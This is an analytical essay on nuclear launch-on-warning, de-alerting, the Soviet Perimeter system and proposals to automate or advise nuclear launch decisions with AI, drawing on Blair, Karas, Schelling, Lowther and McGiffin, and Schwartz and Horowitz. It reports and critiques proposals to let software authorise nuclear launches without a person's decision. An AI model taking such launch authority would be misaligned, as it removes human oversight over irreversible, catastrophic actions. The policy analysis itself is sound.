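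Waiting then has an expected loss of 100*p*, and striking has a certain loss of 40, so striking is the better choice when *p* exceeds 0.4. If the rival has hidden its weapons, a first strike destroys few of them and the loss rises to 90, so the leader would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming. If the leader thought there was a 50 per cent chance that his spies had found the weapons, the expected loss from striking would be 65.

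| What the leader believes about the rival's weapons | Cost of striking first | Striking is cheaper if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Known places, still being activated | 40 | 0.4 |
| Even odds that his spies have found them | 65 | 0.65 |
| Hidden | 90 | 0.9 |

Doubt about custody raises *p*. Suppose the leader sees a 0.2 chance that the rival government will attack, and a separate 0.3 chance that a faction has got hold of some weapons and will fire them. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.44. Neither risk alone would justify striking weapons in known places, but together they pass the threshold.

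The calculation supports only part of the case for prompt readiness, because survivability matters at least as much as speed. Delay matters in this calculation because it gives an attacker time to hit weapons he can find. If he cannot find a submarine, he cannot take advantage of the day it needs to prepare its missiles. A missile that can leave its silo in five minutes may still be a tempting target if the attacker thinks he can destroy it, or the people who would order its launch, within four minutes.

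A state is safer if its rival cannot see where its weapons are, which makes them harder to strike, but can see that they are not ready, which lowers *p*. Ideally, the state would reveal the weapons' condition without revealing their location, but Perkovich's inspections and Seng's secrecy conflict on this point.

The model treats *p* as a fixed number, but Schelling argued that each side's preparations change the other's intentions. It gives the leader only two choices, though a real leader could also disperse his own forces, call his rival, or wait an hour and look again. It counts no deaths outside his own country. Peace may also deserve a score worse than 0. If waiting means losing a conventional war, scored at 20, then the expected score for waiting is 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*), and the threshold for striking at the exposed weapons falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The score of 40 is also open to dispute.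 A leader who thought the loss of even one city unbearable would put it near 100 and would almost never strike.

### The race to re-alert

If both sides have taken their weapons off alert, a quarrel might lead each to hurry them back onto alert for fear that the other would finish first. Karas attributes this warning to Walter Slocombe, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. Karas thought the risks Blair and his allies had described were a legitimate concern, and he considered what a safe scheme would need. He thought each side should be able to see that the other's weapons were off alert, and both should need about the same time to reverse the measures. The measures should also be affordable, and they should not make the weapons easier to destroy or disrupt the treaty negotiations then under way.

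Karas found no measure that convincingly met all these conditions. Timing was a particular difficulty, because the two arsenals were so different that each side could find a reason to think it would lose a race to return weapons to alert. Russia's largest missiles carried ten warheads each, so it would gain more warheads than the United States for each missile it rearmed. But the Americans could put bombers back on alert within days, and those bombers could attack the Russian bases while crews were still working on the missiles. Karas also quotes Blair's own estimate that returning warheads to the whole American silo force would take years, for lack of transport, equipment and trained crews.

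The cheaper measures were hard to check. Removing a component might delay a missile launch by hours or days, but a foreign inspector could not be sure that the missile had no backup part. Rocks piled on a silo lid might be fake. Karas saw no plausible way to show that the crew of a submarine at sea had lowered its readiness. American submarines kept at low readiness would have stayed as hard to find as before, which was a major advantage, but Moscow would have had to take Washington's word that their readiness was low.

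A half-finished scheme could be worse than none. If each side kept a small force on alert that was easier to destroy than the full force had been, both would have more reason to fire first.

Delay may also weaken a nuclear threat that a country relies on to prevent a conventional war. Karas imagined Russia threatening to intervene in a Baltic state, and noted more generally that a slow nuclear response gives an invader time to seize what it wants and stop. The defender might then decide that the lost territory was not worth mutual destruction. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian general whom Karas quotes, argued that launch on warning is partly stabilising because fear of a hasty decision discourages governments from letting a confrontation worsen. Schelling made a similar point about passengers who sit still because their canoe tips easily. Both arguments depend on leaders knowing how unstable their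 situation is, and Schelling complained that the leaders of 1914 had not understood their own mobilisation plans.

Blair answered the fear of a race by arguing that if each side keeps a few hundred weapons that the other cannot destroy, neither gains a useful advantage by being first to add several hundred more. Karas replied that this depends on how much nuclear force one thinks deterrence requires, and he did not expect analysis to settle that. Blair's answer seems strong for the United States, which has submarines at sea. It is much weaker for a state that keeps its only few dozen warheads in storage, because finishing first might determine whether that state has any weapons left.

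Karas also conceded that delay might calm a crisis. Two gunmen who have left their pistols with the barkeeper can still fetch them, but they have a moment to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for. *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, a chapter published by Hoover Press, goes further and argues that the existing war plans are likely to produce a headlong race, and that planners could design slower postures to avoid it. The Russian forces of the late 1990s give this argument some support. Their bombers were off alert and most of their submarines and mobile missiles were at base, so a serious crisis would have set off much visible preparation, even though hundreds of silo missiles were ready to launch at once.

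In the end Karas preferred to use these methods on missiles that the START II treaty (which never entered into force) had already marked for destruction, because neither side would need to rush them back into service.

### An attack on the leadership

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody is left to order their use. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution argued in a 1981 article, "Nuclear Decapitation", that this was the weak point of the superpowers' forces. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) estimated that between 1 and 5 per cent of either superpower's arsenal could disable the other's command system, and thought 1 per cent would probably be enough. Such an attack would leave many individual weapons intact but destroy the organisations that coordinated them.

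He called the "never" half of the always/never dilemma negative control and the "always" half positive control. Negative control dominates in peacetime. He argued that a military that kept its peacetime rules in a severe crisis would risk decisive defeat through the loss of its central command. It therefore has to loosen the rules as war comes closer, and its rival can see some of this happening but has to guess why.

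Slow custody makes the problem worse because it requires more orders. A silo crew needs one message, but a warhead in a depot needs separate people to release, move and fit it before the order to fire. An attack might cut any of the links between them, and a leader who expected that might begin the whole sequence early.

Blair shared the worry about command but drew a different conclusion. His *Strategic Command and Control* traced three decades of attempts to make the American system survive an attack and found it still vulnerable to improved Soviet weapons and to the physical effects of many nuclear explosions. He later proposed a sturdier command system that would allow the president to wait. Prompt launch is cheaper because it uses the command system before an attack can destroy it. Karas observes that military establishments that had to choose between better communications and better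 weapons tended to choose the weapons.

The threat has since spread beyond the two superpowers. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* says the greater danger lies in the command systems of countries other than the United States. A country that fears for its command system may try to protect it in ways that lead to an arms race, or even to an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war.

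Steinbruner's argument does not easily support prompt launch, however. He thought that forces going on alert would interact in ways nobody could predict or fully control, and too quickly for leaders to discover and correct their mistakes. In 1973, for example, American officials ordered an alert as a secret signal to Moscow, apparently without knowing that such an alert could not stay secret. He concluded that governments should concentrate on preventing severe crises rather than count on managing them safely.

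### Authority given in advance

Predelegation is another answer to the threat of decapitation. President Eisenhower approved a general authorisation of this kind in 1957 and detailed instructions by the end of 1959. They allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States or a major assault on its forces abroad, if there was no time to get the president's decision or no way to reach him.

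The arrangement stayed secret for decades. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that campaigns for the release of government records, published documentary evidence of it in 1998 and the instructions themselves in 2001, with some passages still censored. Later releases showed that President Johnson narrowed the arrangement in 1968. Until then, the plans had provided for a full nuclear response, even to a conventional attack, if the president was dead or missing.

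Predelegation makes striking first more dangerous for an enemy, because killing the president no longer prevents retaliation. But an enemy who does not know about the arrangement has no reason to take it into account. Secret instructions may therefore preserve the ability to retaliate without doing much to deter an attack.

They also increase the risk of a war that no president chose. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate commander who faced substantial Russian military action and could not reach the White House might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. From a distant headquarters, the commander would have to judge whether the president was dead or the telephone line was broken, probably with less information than Washington would have had. Karas expected a similar danger in Russia if its leaders responded to a crisis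 by giving more officers the ability to launch.

A second way to preserve the ability to retaliate without the president is to have equipment pass on the order, as in the Soviet Perimeter system. Predelegation at least leaves a person to ask whether the attack is real.

### China's move towards launch on warning

When Karas wrote, there was no reliable information that China could launch on warning. China had a few long-range missiles, which even a small Russian attack might have destroyed. Karas doubted that Beijing would want to discuss their alert status with anyone.

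In 2021 analysts using commercial satellite images found three large fields of new missile silos in China, about 300 in all. The US Department of Defense has told Congress in its annual reports on the Chinese military that China is adopting a form of launch on warning called "early warning counterstrike". The reports describe exercises of this kind since 2017 and a growing network of warning satellites and ground radars. In the December 2025 edition, the department judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile-warning system. China's white paper of November 2025 also suggests a move towards launch on warning.

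Together, this is good evidence that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but weaker evidence that it has decided to do so. A government with warning satellites and loaded silos can still wait for impact before launching. Beijing has not announced a launch-on-warning policy, and most of the detail comes from a rival's military, which does not publish all its sources.

The positions of China's silos are known, which gives China a reason to fire the missiles before an attack arrives. But Karas estimated that an attacker would need about two warheads to destroy one silo missile. Attacking 300 silos would therefore take about 600 warheads, which might discourage an attack even if China never launched on warning.

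Chinese planners may have accepted the argument of this section. A small force in known places, with its warheads stored separately, looks less safe as American sensors and precision weapons improve. Launch on warning would protect China's silo missiles against a first strike, but its leaders would then have to decide within minutes whether a warning was real, as leaders in Washington and Moscow already must. China also has a much shorter record of false alarms to learn from.

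### Weapons that let a state wait

Schelling's answer to mutual alarm was to build forces that could survive an attack and so would not need to fire first. In the chapter that Isegoria reprints, he treats warning time and survivability as partial substitutes that compete for the same money. A government can buy radars and satellites so that it can launch before its weapons are destroyed, or it can harden, hide and move the weapons so that it does not need to launch quickly. He thought survivable weapons gave "double security" because their owner can wait when the evidence is unclear, and a rival who knows this has less reason to fear a panicked launch and can also wait.

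Submarines hidden at sea are the clearest example of a force that can wait until after an attack to retaliate, provided that somebody with authority can still reach them. Karas adds that some kinds of high alert help forces survive without creating any pressure to fire. The United States once kept 30 per cent of its bombers ready to take off at short notice to escape a missile attack, but their crews needed a further order to go on to their targets. A state can therefore move its weapons quickly and still take time before using them, which meets much of the case for readiness without requiring launch on warning.

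Not every nuclear state can afford this answer. Russia in the 1990s lacked the money to keep most of its submarines and mobile missiles away from their bases. Karas also thought American submarines might sink the few Russian submarines at sea before they could fire.

Small arsenals can also increase the fear of surprise attack. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) notes that considering surprise attack can reverse the usual advice on limiting missiles. If an attack would destroy nine missiles in ten, a country that wants ten to survive needs a hundred. If both sides were cut to twenty, each would have only two left after an attack, and so more reason to be nervous. Seng's case for small arsenals therefore holds only while the weapons stay hidden.

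Mobile missiles are safest when dispersed, but if their owner keeps them in garages until a crisis, sending them out will look much like preparing to fire. Submarines on regular patrol avoid this problem. Keeping some of the missiles in the field all year would make their movements routine and therefore less alarming. But if those missiles carry warheads, the soldiers driving them have constant custody of complete nuclear weapons.

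## The case for automatic retaliation

Eisenhower responded to the threat of decapitation by giving some commanders authority in advance. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Westerners usually call the Dead Hand. Defenders argue that such systems discourage an attack on the leadership, as predelegation does, and also give leaders less reason to hurry.

### How Perimeter works

The most detailed account of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it and later described it to *Wired*. In his account, the system stays mostly dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then monitor for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If they detect any, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff's war room still work. If the links work, and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack,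 it shuts down, because officials who could order a response are presumably alive. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book about the system, says three duty officers in that bunker would have to decide whether to launch small command rockets. These would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles. The rockets are the best-documented part of the system. Soviet engineers flew them seven times between 1979 and 1986, with one flight only partly successful, and the system entered service in January 1985.

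On these accounts, a false radar track could not set Perimeter off, because its sensors detect explosions, not missiles in flight. Someone must also have switched the system on, the links to Moscow must have failed, and the officers must choose to act. But a conventional war might cut those links while the system was on, leaving only the sensors and the officers to prevent a mistake.

### Conflicting testimony

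Former Soviet officials interviewed in the early 1990s by BDM, an American defence contractor, disagreed about whether the machine could launch missiles by itself. General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would launch all the missiles automatically, even if every command centre had been destroyed. General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a former adviser to the Central Committee, said the system was working by the early 1980s but someone had to activate it. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said designers had drawn up an automatic version but Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

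Most of these accounts are consistent if there were two designs, a fully automatic one that the leadership rejected and a semi-automatic one that it built. Hoffman gives this explanation, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also holds that a person has to act before any launch. Blair's descriptions changed. In 1993 the *New York Times* reported his account of an automated system that signalled the rockets once it was switched on and its conditions were met. By 2007 he was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". The two-design explanation is still an inference from interviews, and Korobushin's statement contradicts it.

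Less is known about the system's present state. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* quotes the commander of Russia's missile forces, who said in 2011 that Perimeter was on "combat duty", and a former commander who said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". Both men had reason to want Americans to believe this. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, mentions media reports that the system now uses AI, but no public evidence shows what software it runs or whether officers still sit in the bunker. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online post, and President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. The exchange gave no new information about the equipment, though it showed that the name still works as a threat.

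### Whether it lets leaders wait

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. Without it, a Soviet leader who received a warning had to choose within minutes between launching on evidence that might be false and risking death before he could order anything. Perimeter let him switch the system on and wait to see whether any explosions followed, because the officers in the bunker could retaliate even after his death.

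This puts Perimeter closer to retaliation after impact than to launch on warning. It removes one reason for haste, but the weapons still may not survive. A command rocket cannot launch a missile that an American warhead has already destroyed in its silo. Most of Russia's submarines and mobile missiles were at base in the 1990s, so a leader who waited might have preserved the order to retaliate but lost much of the force that would carry it out. Danilevich said that better early warning and readier missiles had made an automatic trigger unnecessary. He apparently saw prompt launch as a substitute for it, whereas Yarynich hoped that Perimeter would be a substitute for prompt launch. No leader is known to have held back because Perimeter was on.

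The purpose Yarynich describes also does not require the enemy to know about Perimeter, whereas deterrence does. Soviet secrecy therefore fits his explanation better than the idea that Moscow built the system to frighten Washington. Two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, claim, without giving a date, that once the United States learned of Perimeter it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. Blair's account appeared in the American press two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

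### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed an automatic retaliation system for the United States because they feared the president would run out of time to respond to an attack. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, less than half the time they give for a ballistic missile from a submarine. They also worried about stealthy cruise missiles, which radar may not pick up.

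They discussed three other remedies first. The United States could make its missiles mobile and its command system tougher, so that it could absorb an attack and respond later, but this would mean accepting many American deaths and rewriting a modernisation plan then expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to attack. They also suggested placing missiles near Russian and Chinese territory to frighten both governments into negotiating, as they believed had happened with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In their fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. AI would then detect an attack, select a response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. They did not insist on this option and conceded that AI was "no panacea".

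The American system would differ from Perimeter more than the title suggests. Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions have occurred and communication with Moscow has been lost. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so it could launch before any had landed and while the president was still alive. It would automate launch on warning, and a leader who switched it on would lose the chance to wait, which Yarynich valued.

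They filled in the details five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the new president would work with advisers to choose a response to each of a range of possible first strikes. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the preselected response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary. To prevent errors, several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each step, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

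That safeguard would restore human judgement only when the algorithms disagreed. Differently designed algorithms can still make the same mistake if they were trained on the same simulations or use data from the same faulty sensor. And if people have to resolve every unclear case, the system loses its speed in the cases where a president would most want time to think.

Automation would also save less time than it appears to. Even if software reduced assessment, briefing and deliberation to nothing, sending the order and launching the silo missiles would take about five minutes on Blair's figures. A missile that arrived in six minutes would leave about one minute to detect it. Software cannot respond to a stealthy missile that the sensors miss. Perimeter's design suits that threat better because it responds to the explosion.

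### Objections to the American proposal

In *Whither Skynet?*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputed the threat itself. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives the president more time, although nobody can predict where it will land. Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, can threaten ports but cannot reach the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one since the Cold War. He thought Russia had designed the new weapons to get past missile defences, as Putin had openly said.

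O'Brien's second objection was that the system's data could be unreliable. An adversary has a strong incentive to feed false information to American sensors before a war, and once fighting starts it may destroy the sensors and the networks that connect them. Lowther and McGiffin had cited a program that plays the board game Go, but O'Brien replied that such a program always has accurate data on where the stones are. He argued that a system designed to ignore missing or strange data would be no quicker than the people it replaced. He preferred mobile command posts, letters of last resort for submarine captains, and an Air Force One that could refuel in flight, which would give the president more hours in a fairly safe place.

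In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) reports similar doubts from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Horowitz saw a risk in training a warning algorithm only on simulated attacks, and he thought a country sure it could retaliate could tolerate losing some warning time. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means the first has already landed. That is true, but their own system would not stop the incoming missiles either. It could save American lives only by deterring the attack or destroying enemy weapons not yet fired. Peter Singer of the think tank New America told Motherboard that some of their suggestions, such as better reconnaissance, were good and that others crossed into "bad science fictionland".

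Horowitz's argument depends largely on submarines staying hidden. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview with two former American officials, Chris McGuire said he was "profoundly worried" that AI would make large submarines detectable, and that the United States could not count on hiding them over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi did not think such detection was close. If McGuire is right, the pressure to launch quickly will grow. Even so, McGuire opposed automating the decision. He argued that the American chain of command has backups in case of a strike on the leadership and trains its people to carry out a valid order, so removing the president would add a large risk for a small gain. He thought an automated system made more sense for Russia, because he believed its leaders do not trust their people to fire.

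### An experiment on British politicians and the public

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) later tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. *Out of the Loop* starts from Schelling's comparison of a nuclear crisis to two drivers heading straight for each other. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel has a good chance of winning, because the other driver knows that he cannot swerve. A leader who gives the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

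Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the other two, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign of such an attack. People kept control of the launch in one of these versions, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that Russia had switched the AI system on.

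The first public survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents. All of them read the ambiguous threat, and each of the two explicit threats then went to about half of them. The text stated that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped that sentence because a real system might allow an override. The third, in October 2024, also left it out. Its respondents were 117 Members of Parliament, who read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order.

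When the threat was made explicit in the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among MPs, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3 per cent to 38.5 per cent when the threat was under human control, and to 39.1 per cent when it was automated. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

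| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Willingness to back down | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2023 (800) | 12.3 points higher | 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | Higher | Slightly higher, not statistically significant | Higher |
| MPs, 2024 (117) | 0.56 points higher, not significant | Support for crossing the line 9 points lower | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

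Members of the public found the automated threat more believable, but in the second survey this did not make them clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought voters would more readily forgive a retreat from a machine. They did not test either explanation. Nine points in a sample of 117 is about ten or eleven people. On a seven-point scale, an explicit threat under human control raised the MPs' resistance to crossing the line by 0.39 over the ambiguous threat, and automation raised it by a further 0.18.

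The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the ambiguous warning, explicit nuclear threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, want significantly more defence spending and become less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automation did not add significantly to these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong. A government making an open nuclear threat would therefore lose little more goodwill abroad by automating it.

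Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They also discuss the difficulty of convincing an enemy that the system is on, which the experiment avoided by telling respondents that it was. No government would show an enemy its launch software, because the enemy might find a weakness, and any government that expected to gain from automation could claim to have it whether or not it did. Schwartz and Horowitz think such a claim would be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust his officers, or from a leader losing a war.

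The experiment provides limited support for a system like Perimeter. It tested a threat to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional intervention. A sane leader might well not carry out that threat, so taking the choice away from him could make it more believable. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already much easier to believe, and automation strengthens it mainly when the enemy hopes to kill everyone who could give the order.

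### A threat that nobody can withdraw

The War on the Rocks article that mentions the reports about Perimeter and AI quotes Schelling's view that the more automatic the response is, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". The threat is believable because no one can cancel the launch, but that also means no one can stop a launch triggered by mistake. A leader who can cancel a launch when the sensors are wrong can also cancel it when they are right, and an enemy may gamble that he will lose his nerve.

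Suppose, for illustration, that in a severe crisis there is a 2 per cent chance of a deliberate nuclear attack and a 1 per cent chance of a convincing false alarm. If people would catch nine false alarms in ten, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1 per cent under human control and 1 per cent under automation. To make nuclear war less likely overall, automation would have to reduce the chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.9 percentage points, or nearly half. It would prevent few attacks if the enemy already expects retaliation from submarines. Perimeter would do better on this test than the American proposal, because a false warning of incoming missiles cannot trigger its sensors.

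The inputs may also be wrong even when the equipment works. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, and its results contributed to the war scare of 1983. A hacker could also corrupt the data. And if both sides had automated launch on warning, a mistaken launch by one would be a real attack on the other, whose system would retaliate as designed, bringing both sides into a nuclear war.

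Lowther and McGiffin's plan does not solve this problem. It lets the president switch the system to automatic. He can presumably switch it back, so an adversary might try to frighten him into doing that. If he cannot, nobody can stop the system from acting on an error.

### Authorisation given in advance

Under the current American procedure, the president authorises a particular strike after hearing that a particular attack is under way. Under the dead-hand plan, he would instead approve rules that link kinds of attack to responses. In automatic mode, software would later judge whether an attack had come and what kind it was. According to War on the Rocks, the plan avoids giving AI "decision-making authority" because the president would have chosen every response himself.

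But the software would look for the closest scenario, and a real attack might not be close to any of them. Suppose the president had chosen a massive response to a massive Russian attack and a limited one to a single missile, and the sensors then reported nine missiles from waters where both Russian and Chinese submarines patrol. He would not have decided what to do in that case, so the response would depend on how the programmers had defined "closest".

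Deciding in peacetime has advantages, because the president could take days, consult lawyers and change his mind. Lowther and McGiffin are right that a president who takes no part in nuclear exercises will face the choice for the first time with minutes to make it. But preparing in advance would be just as useful in manual mode, where he could review his earlier choice and reject it. He cannot know in advance why missiles would be flying. The other government might be calling to explain that its launch was an accident, or his own forces might have fired first.

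If the president dies, his authority passes to a successor, who might want to wait, respond differently or end the war. A system that carried out the dead president's instructions could launch before the successor was able to give any orders. An officer with predelegated authority could at least try to find out whether a successor was alive.

Leaders can also delegate part of their authority in advance. ChinaTalk's other guest, Vaddi, imagined a president who approves a single option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the individual targets. The president would know the facts of the crisis when he decided to use nuclear weapons, but nobody would approve each strike. Vaddi said that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now, though he could imagine people seeing benefits in it in 30 years. McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons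 for the foreseeable future. He thought the first decision to use nuclear weapons was the one that clearly has to stay with a person, and expected governments to delegate many of the later decisions.

Perimeter, as Yarynich and Hoffman describe it, leaves the final decision to three officers in a bunker, who could refuse to launch. They would know that someone had switched the system on, that its sensors had registered nuclear explosions and that contact with Moscow had been lost. They would probably not know who had attacked, or whether anyone was still trying to stop the war. If Soviet leaders automated the system because they distrusted their own people, as McGuire suggests, it is odd that they left this decision to three officers. According to Hoffman, the Soviets had looked at a blueprint for a fully automatic system and thought it was "absolutely crazy".

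## The case for AI that advises while people authorise

Lowther and McGiffin would let software authorise a launch under rules the president had approved in advance. Other American officials and analysts want AI to give the president and his officers better information, while people make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

Advocates of advisory AI start with the present system. American crews learn of an incoming missile from computers that interpret sensor signals, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated. The president then hears a summary and chooses from options that other people wrote. Since he already depends on machines and prepared advice, the argument goes, both should be good. Robert Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation in Washington, takes this furthest in *AI Can Play a Limited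 but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He argues that if AI models can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use them.

US Strategic Command has stated its plans in general terms. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in an October 2024 speech quoted by Saalman that AI would inform decisions faster but must never make them. Five months later he told the Senate that the command needed data scientists with AI expertise, and he sought ways to "bridge the gap" to adopting AI in the nuclear systems. Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads the command, told its 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems. Correll listed these as separate efforts, so he may not have meant that AI is going into NC3 itself.

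In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, gives more guarded support. He accepts that AI could improve warning, arms-control monitoring and warhead safety, but expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in a launch.

### Combining sensor data

The United States now relies on a few large satellites, which a former head of Strategic Command called "big, fat, juicy targets", and is adding networks of cheaper ones. A larger network is harder to destroy but produces more data for warning crews to compare. Hays reports that the military is exploring AI to help tell real launches from space debris and reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories against a cluttered background.

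With such a tool, the crew would receive one combined track instead of several separate readings. They might reach an assessment sooner, but the larger benefit would be fewer false alarms. A reflection that the software correctly dismissed would never reach a threat conference or require a decision from the president.

Combining the data can undermine the rule that warning must come from independent sources. Suppose satellites and radars each give a convincing false picture on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day about once in a million days. If all the data then passes through one program that misreads both sources on one day in 10,000, a false double confirmation becomes about a hundred times more likely. Hays wants any new software to preserve the separate indications. If the screen showed the satellite and radar readings beside the combined estimate,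 a crew member could still object that only one of them had detected anything.

### Judging whether an attack is real

A track indicates that something is flying, but officers still have to judge whether it is an attack, a test, an accident or false data planted by hackers.

Hays suggests building three independent AI systems for NC3. One would run every day, and the other two would stay isolated until an alert, when each would give its own assessment. He takes the idea partly from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that compared the outputs of several contractors' models for finding objects in surveillance images.

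The American dead-hand plan also used several algorithms, but in its automatic mode their agreement could launch missiles. In Hays's design the results would go to people, and would be most useful when the systems disagreed. Officers on the conference call would then know that the evidence supported more than one reading, and anyone who wanted to wait could cite the disagreement. They would learn less from agreement, since the systems might all be making the same mistake.

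AI might also move the judgement to before any launch, the period American planners call "left of launch" because of its position on a timeline. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses government documents and contracting records to argue that AI is entering the nuclear arsenal in this way. It describes systems for predicting a nuclear launch and for finding equipment that the United States could disable to prevent one.

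A tool that recognised preparations a day ahead would give the president far more time than one that analysed a launch in seconds. He could use the day to talk to the other government or to attack the launchers. His evidence would be weaker, since he would be judging movements on the ground instead of missiles in flight. As in 1914, defensive preparations might look like offensive ones. Hays warns that predictive software might suggest a first strike before political leaders had time to examine the idea.

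### Generating options

Strategic Command supplements its prepared war plans with what it calls adaptive nuclear planning, which fits an option to the current crisis. Devising a new option can take hours or days. If software shortened that time, the president could consider a smaller or later strike that was not on the prepared list. Hays imagines something like a wargame running in near real time that would estimate how an adversary might respond and identify courses of action that planners had missed.

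Peters gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose the United States were fighting China and considered destroying a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model of China's leaders, aims and forces might give these chances for the Chinese response:

| Response | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| None | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the American base in Guam | 10% |
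| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

Commanders would receive a forecast like this for each option and treat it as one input among several. A planner who favoured the strike for its military value might decide against it after seeing a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear response.

It would be very hard to find out whether the 12 per cent figure was right. Peters himself calls such situations "largely unprecedented". If the true chance of a nuclear reply was 12 per cent in each crisis, the probability of ten comparable crises passing without one would be about 28 per cent. If the true chance was 20 per cent, it would be about 11 per cent. Even ten crises without a nuclear reply would be too few to tell the two apart, and there have not been ten comparable crises. Peters's case depends on the models predicting better than people, and nobody can test that directly.

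A supporter could reply that human advisers have no better record in nuclear wars, and that a model built on stated assumptions at least lets others challenge those assumptions. This reply is weaker for language models, because their reasoning is harder to trace. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that they were still "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for the intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. They have improved since, but the improvement did not come from experience with real nuclear crises. Peters cites simulations in which AI often used nuclear weapons as a reason to keep the decision with people, but they might also be a reason to distrust the forecasts.

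The value of these tools depends heavily on the time available. Shanahan points out that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises, but only minutes if they plan to launch on warning. Advisers with several days could question the assumptions, run a rival model and consult people who know the Chinese leadership. A ranked list would probably steer a president with only six minutes towards the top option. Hays would have the screen show the trade-offs between several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, so that the president could consider more than a yes or a no.

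### Checking and routing messages

A launch order already travels over several channels at once, because an enemy may jam, hack or destroy some of them. Hays reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software that defends important networks without waiting for a human operator. Similar tools could detect a broken link and send the order by another path. The crews would receive the same order, and it would be more likely to arrive intact.

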